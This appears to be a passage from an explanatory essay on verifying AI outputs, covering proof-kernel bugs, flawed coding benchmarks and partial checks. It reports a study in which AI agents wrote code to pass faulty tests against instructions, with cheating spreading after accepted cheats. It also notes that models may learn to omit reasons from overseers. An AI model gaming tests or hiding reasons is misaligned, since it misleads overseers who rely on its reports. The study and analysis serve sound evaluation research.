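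Shared errors weaken an ensemble of judges, but a solver looking for weaknesses can also defeat checkers whose errors are independent. If two checkers had unrelated bugs that each affected one ordinary proof in a million, only one in a trillion would trigger both by chance. But the solver can put both exploits into the same proof. Independent errors therefore give much less protection against a search than against chance.

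Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report. An AI system from OpenAI then helped them find several more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. Just before de Moura's account, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The later bugs suggest that a second checker can help, although the developers found them through a deliberate search, not because nanoda had rejected a published proof.

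*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean came with four additional kernels by October. One of them now has a formal proof that its checking method never accepts a contradiction, assuming that a standard form of set theory is consistent. Bugs in the software used to build and run that kernel could still cause errors, so Lean also includes a version translated into another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same bugs.

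A kernel bug has a definite fix because the rules specify exactly what the kernel should accept. Adversarial training can make a learned judge harder to fool, but no comparable set of rules defines which answers it should accept.

### Software tests

Passing a test suite shows that a program gave the expected results on a limited number of inputs, but the developer usually wants it to work on others too. One program that Stroebl and colleagues examined was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

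Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. The auditors reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Those make up 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

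In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.

When tests reject most correct work, a solver may need inside knowledge to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release history, so its success on that problem depended partly on memory.

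OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem that human reviewers chose most often was weak tests, which could let an incomplete solution pass. The figure was 4.1% in an audit by AI agents in which a researcher made the final judgment. Both of these percentages count tasks with weak tests, so they don't show how many wrong solutions passed.

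The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving all the others would give a score of only 70%. The best models must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether by guessing unstated requirements, remembering them or submitting incomplete work.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

If a test rejects every correct solution, it can accept only cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included one such test. An agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or write code specifically to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Some agents also saw a record of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, were:

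| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |

Vaid traced the 33% to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when they had an empty record and did not receive this sentence.

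The resampling example treated each draw as independent. In Vaid's teams, one false acceptance made others more likely, even though the models' weights did not change. An accepted cheat may have signaled that cheating was allowed, but it also showed the other agents how to pass the test. That demonstration helps explain why most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

A note that an audit had reversed a false acceptance reduced copying only partly, from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The rate was 33% for teams with an empty record, so this result alone doesn't show how much the rejected examples added to the cheating.

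Warnings from honest agents worked better when the tests had not already accepted the cheat. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. With one planted cheater at the start, no submissions marked as accepted, and no warnings from honest agents, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

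The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the figures don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work. They still suggest that developers should check work before adding it to a shared record and leave out work that fails the check.

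### Tasks without a sound checker

No program can accept good medical advice and reliably reject everything else, or do the same for judgments about which research project to pursue. One obstacle is that nobody can state exactly what the answer must achieve, as a mathematician can for a theorem. Even when the question is exact, an answer in ordinary language can be hard to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten mathematics research problems whose proofs were hard to check without expert review.

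Developers can still check parts of an answer. A program can confirm that a cited paper exists, that a quotation appears in it, or that a calculation is correct. If every good answer passes such a check, then for any policy π,

average true value under π ≤ share of π's outputs that pass.

A partial check gives an upper bound on the share of right answers, while a sound checker gives a lower bound. If 80% of answers pass a partial check, at most 80% are right, but if a sound checker accepts 80%, at least 80% are right.

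Suppose 20% of a model's research recommendations contain a calculation error, 30% rest on poor judgment, and the two faults are independent. Then 56% of the recommendations have neither fault. If a program rejects every recommendation with a calculation error, 70% of those that pass have neither fault. Drawing more recommendations and applying the same check can't raise that share. Training against the check could make the model's judgment worse without lowering its pass rate, but no recommendation with a calculation error will pass, however strong the optimization.

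Partial checks are most valuable when they cover the worst faults. A program can't check whether an AI agent has chosen a good supplier, but it can block any payment above a fixed limit, whatever reason the agent gives.

A developer can also ask for answers in a form that makes more of the work checkable. A model that recommends one of two machines could list its assumptions and supply a program that calculates the costs. A computer could run the program while an expert checks the assumptions. Lean divides the work in a similar way, with people checking the statement and the kernel checking the proof. But the machine with lower calculated costs may still be the wrong choice, for reasons missing from both the assumptions and the program. If the developer trains the model on the expert's approval, the model may learn to leave those reasons out.
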